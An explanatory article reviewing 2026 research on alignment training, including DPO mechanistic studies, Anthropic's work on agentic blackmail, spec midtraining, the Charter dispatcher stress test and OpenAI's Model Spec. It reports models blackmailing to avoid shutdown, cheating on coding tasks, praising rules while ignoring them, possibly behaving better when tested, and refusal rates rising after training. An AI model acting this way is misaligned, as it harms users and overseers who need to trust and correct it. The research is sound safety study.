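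Inoculation has its own drawbacks. The model still cheats, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can tell a model that cheating is fine when the task is crucial, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the inoculating one. For GPT-4.1, this happened less, but still happened, when the model had trained on answers it wrote itself, as models do in reinforcement learning.

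### What preference training changes inside a model

Hinton's comparison of RLHF to paint on a rusty car looks apt when a fault reappears as soon as the setting changes. Researchers have tested a similar idea by comparing models' internal activity before and after preference training.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first located components that made toxic words more likely, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But no part of the network had changed much, including the components they had located. Many tiny adjustments had shifted the model's activity so that it triggered those components less. They concluded that training had bypassed the ability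 rather than removed it, and a small internal change was enough to bring the toxicity back.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the toxic components to the activity levels those components had after DPO. If quieter toxic components were the whole explanation, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did, but the reduction was only 2.5% to 24% as large. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the network's neurons, slightly more than half of which moved away from toxicity while the others moved towards it. If 55 of every 100 neurons each moved one unit away from toxicity and the other 45 each moved one unit towards it, these small shifts would add up to a net change of ten units away from toxicity.

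Preference training therefore changes the network itself but can leave the old ability in place. Both studies used DPO on fairly small models and measured only abusive language, so they can't show how RLHF affects a model's tendency to blackmail someone.

It isn't necessarily a fault if a model keeps the ability to write abuse. A model has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum or translate a novel, and a person with excellent judgement still knows plenty of insults. The ability becomes a problem if the model's restraint depends on conversations resembling those in its training.

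Gupta and colleagues found some evidence of this in their five models. In each, they identified a direction in the internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and was closely related to refusal. In four of the five, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Weaker activity was also a useful warning sign of unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with one without, the unsafe run had the weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

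But the signal is only part of the mechanism. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all rather than making safer calls. Strengthening the signal further nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the model's output. A shop that used this method on refunds could end up refusing one to the customer whose message it had ignored for a month.

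## Does teaching reasons carry further than rewarding answers?

A shop owner who wants a new assistant to decide refunds fairly can correct the assistant's mistakes and also explain why returns have a deadline. An assistant who knows the reason can work out what to do when a customer's message was ignored, even without having seen such a case before. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere tested whether something similar works on language models.

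### The gap in Claude 4's training

Anthropic's work began with a failure by its own model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had resorted to blackmail or similar harm 22% of the time in three artificial dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such actions, or training on other work, such as programming, might have produced them as a side effect. The safety training might also have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in stories.

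They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. RLHF on ordinary conversations had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted with tools. More reinforcement learning for harmlessness made a model behave better in the dilemmas, so that kind of training probably hadn't encouraged blackmail. But the run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't rule out that training on programming contributed. MacDiarmid's experiments had already shown that a model which learns to cheat on code can misbehave elsewhere.

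The idea that models fall back on pretraining has some independent support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies they had learned earlier.

### Good actions, with and without reasons

The obvious fix was to train on dilemmas very close to those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

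They also tried choosing the transcripts by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well. The team thinks the preference model, like Claude, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

Next they gave the model extra instructions for writing its answers, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against an unjust rule while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without them. The agent still did the right thing, but it now gave ethical reasons for it. In one transcript, an agent could have altered performance figures that compared it unfairly with another system. It called this falsifying records and decided to object through the proper channels. Training on answers like these cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

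The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be allowed to shut down without human approval. Staff respond too slowly to stop the attacks, but an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. The model declines to name a figure because it lacks details about the grid. It asks what caused the earlier accident and suggests allowing automatic action only where engineers can easily reverse it.

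| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful choices in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. This matters more than the last percentage point, because training on copies of a test can make the test a poor measure of behaviour elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

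The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence for teaching reasons, but another result complicates the conclusion. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it. When the team skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrevised answers dealt with the same dilemmas, and the model that wrote them had been told to follow the constitution, so training on answers that discuss ethics is evidently not enough to reduce misbehaviour much. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice itself or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

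### Documents about a character

A model gets most of its knowledge from documents, so Anthropic also tried synthetic document training. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other texts about the constitution, some of them critical, as well as stories about AI systems that behave as the constitution recommends. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on these texts, then briefly gave it ordinary chat training. A large collection with many stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with much less other training.

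The most surprising result came from an experiment in which the team added about 12,000 stories showing an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many described only an awkward exchange with a user, but adding them cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A story can include a character's reasons for acting, which a transcript of good behaviour often leaves out. The team doesn't know whether that explains the effect, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

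Documents also taught models the constitution better than questions and answers with the same information. Kutasov's team suspects that a model trained on unfamiliar answers may learn that the assistant makes things up. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reduced misbehaviour further.

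### One set of examples, two lessons

Many policies can fit the same rated answers, and training on documents can influence which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications of a model's values, one explaining a preference for cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordable things and the other by a fondness for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, a step called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

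The copies drew different lessons from the conversations. The first preferred affordable things when asked about art, transport or fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so the explanation and the examples both contributed.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic dilemmas in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. Together, the documents and examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another.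 Fine-tuning alone, on examples in which the model reasoned before it answered, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. However, the specification dealt directly with self-preservation, which the test also measures, so the results show transfer to a new format more than to a new moral problem.

The documents mainly reduced the number of examples models needed. Models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do as well on the same tests as models that weren't. But when trained on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, the newer Qwen model showed almost no misbehaviour even without the documents.

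Another experiment compared explanations with rules directly, using three specifications that contained the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did better against one failure, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm. In the older Qwen model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the newer one, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

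### When 2% of the examples disagree

None of the later examples in the cheese experiment contradicted the specification, but real training data is less consistent. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples do contradict the specification.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in pretraining. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly among qualified crews. Others read about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. The researchers tested them on assignments where the two differed. These are the results for their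 largest model, which has 110 billion parameters and had read 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents described | Choice measured | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Follows the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | Takes the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

Only 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect of the Charter documents. So few could be enough because the other 98% of the examples were assignments that both motives would produce, which gave no evidence about which motive the trainer wanted. If each of the 164 were only 1.1 times as likely to come from a dispatcher interested in profit as from one with the other motive, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by about six million.

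The result should still worry a developer who hopes that good documents will make up for careless rewards. Raters who slightly favour flattery or confident mistakes can easily push the share of contrary examples above 2%. Unlike this collection, a realistic one would also contain many examples that clearly support the right motive. But when Baines and colleagues used a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured each motive and the rest fitted both, whichever motive the model had learned from its documents still weakened.

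The model that had switched to profit still praised the Charter. In conversation, it recalled the rules and said it preferred them to profit about as often as the model that still followed them, so a company that only asked its model about its values would not have detected the switch.

Models also did poorly at following rules that the documents described but no later example demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. The large model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been trained on the Charter. The figures for a smaller Gemma model were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases in the documents with descriptions, so part of it came from those cases.

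Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. When the team rewarded correct assignments instead of having the model imitate them, the Charter documents made almost no difference to a model that answered without reasoning first. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Although the experiment is a harsh test of midtraining, it is an imperfect test of teaching reasons, because someone who understood that the Charter aimed at fairness still couldn't guess that a crew's registry rank breaks the final tie. The models failed to apply rules they had read, which is different from failing to derive a new rule from its purpose. Baines and colleagues also ran most versions only once, using published methods, and they expect that AI companies have better ones.

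An earlier OpenAI experiment also had a negative result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, with their reasons for avoiding the alternative. Another copy was trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly. Both were then trained in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The documents about good choices helped on multiple-choice questions close to their subject matter. On agentic tests, neither copy differed significantly on average from a model trained without either set of documents. On most conversational tests, the two copies scored about the same as each other, and never worse than the model without the documents.

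OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made misbehaviour a more familiar topic, which could help a model learn to avoid it later. The two companies' results don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, whereas Anthropic's best models also learned from careful examples and rewards. Li's results also depended on combining documents with other training. Documents seem to be useful alongside good training but a poor replacement for it.

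### Rewarding good traits

If narrow training in bad behaviour can make a model behave worse in general, narrow training in good behaviour might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Their study is the best evidence that rewards can produce broadly good behaviour without training on documents about a constitution.

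The researchers chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties changed places. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve areas, including health, law and engineering. One might involve a patient coming off a medicine, and another a risky software update that engineers should install in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared that model with one trained for the same amount on the usual data alone.

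The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, including some of OpenAI's own. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

In a stricter version, the added conversations were only about health. The model trained on them beat its comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. On one of these, which measures how often a model avoids cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the score rose from 14% to 40%.

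Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the conversations would have helped regardless of what they rewarded. They trained another model on the same 5% but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven, so the subject matter alone can't explain the gain.

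The rewards came from synthetic criteria rather than raters' preferences, so this result isn't strictly about RLHF. It supports learning from rewards when somebody has described in some detail what deserves a reward. It also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of rewards from the effect of reasons, because several of the criteria favoured answers that set out their assumptions and uncertainties.

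### Reasons, character, quality or coverage

Broader coverage in the training data accounts for some of these improvements. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chats in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and made the standing instructions longer and more varied. They left the requests unchanged and added no moral reasoning, but the model improved faster on the agentic dilemmas. The gain was small but statistically significant. Because the team made both changes at once, the tools may not account for all of it. Even so, a model seems to behave better around tools partly because it has seen tools during safety training.

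But coverage alone doesn't explain the results. Advice to users helped more per token than the dilemmas most like the test, and OpenAI's conversations about health reduced cheating on code. The effect of rewriting shows that the quality of the answers mattered too, but that explains little until someone says what makes an answer good for this purpose.

An explanation based on character fits the widest range of results. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of assistant, and each training example is evidence about which kind it should be. Refusing to blackmail somebody is weak evidence, because a decent assistant would refuse, but so would a timid one or one that hadn't noticed the opportunity. A refusal that comes with good reasons rules out more of the other kinds. On this view, reasons help because they make an example more informative.

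A model's good traits may be only loosely connected. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of alignment. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, but only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.11. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% when the scores were randomly shuffled. If character alone determined the scores, they should have been much more strongly correlated.

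Reasons probably explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. Li's comparison of explanations with subrules is the fairest test of reasons, because the two specifications were equally long and shared the same five rules. The subrules helped as well. So the evidence favours adding reasons to examples and rewards. It doesn't show that a model taught only reasons would behave well, and the Charter experiments suggest that it often wouldn't.

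### How far to trust the results

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, using training data that outsiders can't inspect. Li's team used open models and published its code. Baines's team, outside the companies, confirmed that midtraining can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, then showed how easily the effect breaks. OpenAI's publication of a negative result is also mildly reassuring, since a company interested only in good publicity could have withheld it.

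Models did much of the writing and judging. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude wrote the dilemmas and revised the advice to users, and a model filtered out transcripts in which the agent misbehaved. If Claude has a blind spot about ethics, the training data and the automated audit may both contain it. This casts more doubt on broad scores for good behaviour than on the figures for blackmail, which is fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI's evaluations included some with criteria written by doctors and 16 with data from real use of its products. The new model did better on 14 of those 16, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

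A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluations based on real conversations make this less likely but do not rule it out.

A model can state good reasons without acting on them, as the dispatcher did when it praised the Charter and ignored it. Anthropic found a similar but milder gap in models trained on the constitution, which gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Still, the main results in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments measure what models did in the dilemmas rather than what they said about ethics.

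The models may have learned caution rather than judgement. In all of Anthropic's dilemmas the right course is to refrain from something drastic, so a model that had only become more cautious would pass. There is some sign of this in OpenAI's results, where the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on its alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Among cases where neither the old model nor the new one refused, the new one still did better on almost every test. But its advantage nearly disappeared on a test of scheming, and it did no better on a test of deception in its written reasoning.

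Changing one decisive fact, as with the shop's late returns, would help test whether a model's stated reason drives its decision. In one transcript from Anthropic, a model about to be shut down considers blackmail and four other options, then accepts the shutdown, citing the approval of the company's leaders. If that approval is behind the decision, the model should act differently when an employee is shutting it down without permission. It might alert a manager, though it still shouldn't blackmail anyone. A model that always accepts shutdown would give the same answer in both cases. The reported results of these experiments don't include such a comparison.

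### Judgement in the developers' own rules

Both companies now say they want models to use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution relies on the idea that values and judgement generalise better than unexplained rules. In Li and colleagues' account of the argument, a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover, where a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The opposing argument is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, so a longer and more explicit set of rules would be safer. Li and colleagues' experiment gave some support to each side.

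OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave, has moved in the same direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, avoiding harm, honesty, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. It drops most of the detailed rules about style.

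The Spec also limits that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Anthropic's training examples were similarly based on instructions for the model to object to unjust rules and then let people decide.

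The documents still differ in emphasis. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of principles for action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the update widened the difference. He regrets that OpenAI treated "love humanity" as a matter of style and removed its separate section. He also complains that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show what the model should do when those principles conflict.

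In the dispatcher experiments, examples that fitted both the Charter and profit didn't determine which motive the models learned, so the motive came from elsewhere. A few clear cases outweighed thousands of ambiguous ones. This suggests that if a developer wants a model to put honesty before a user's comfort, or the user's wishes before the model's own opinion, the training has to include cases where the two conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on the five values and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.
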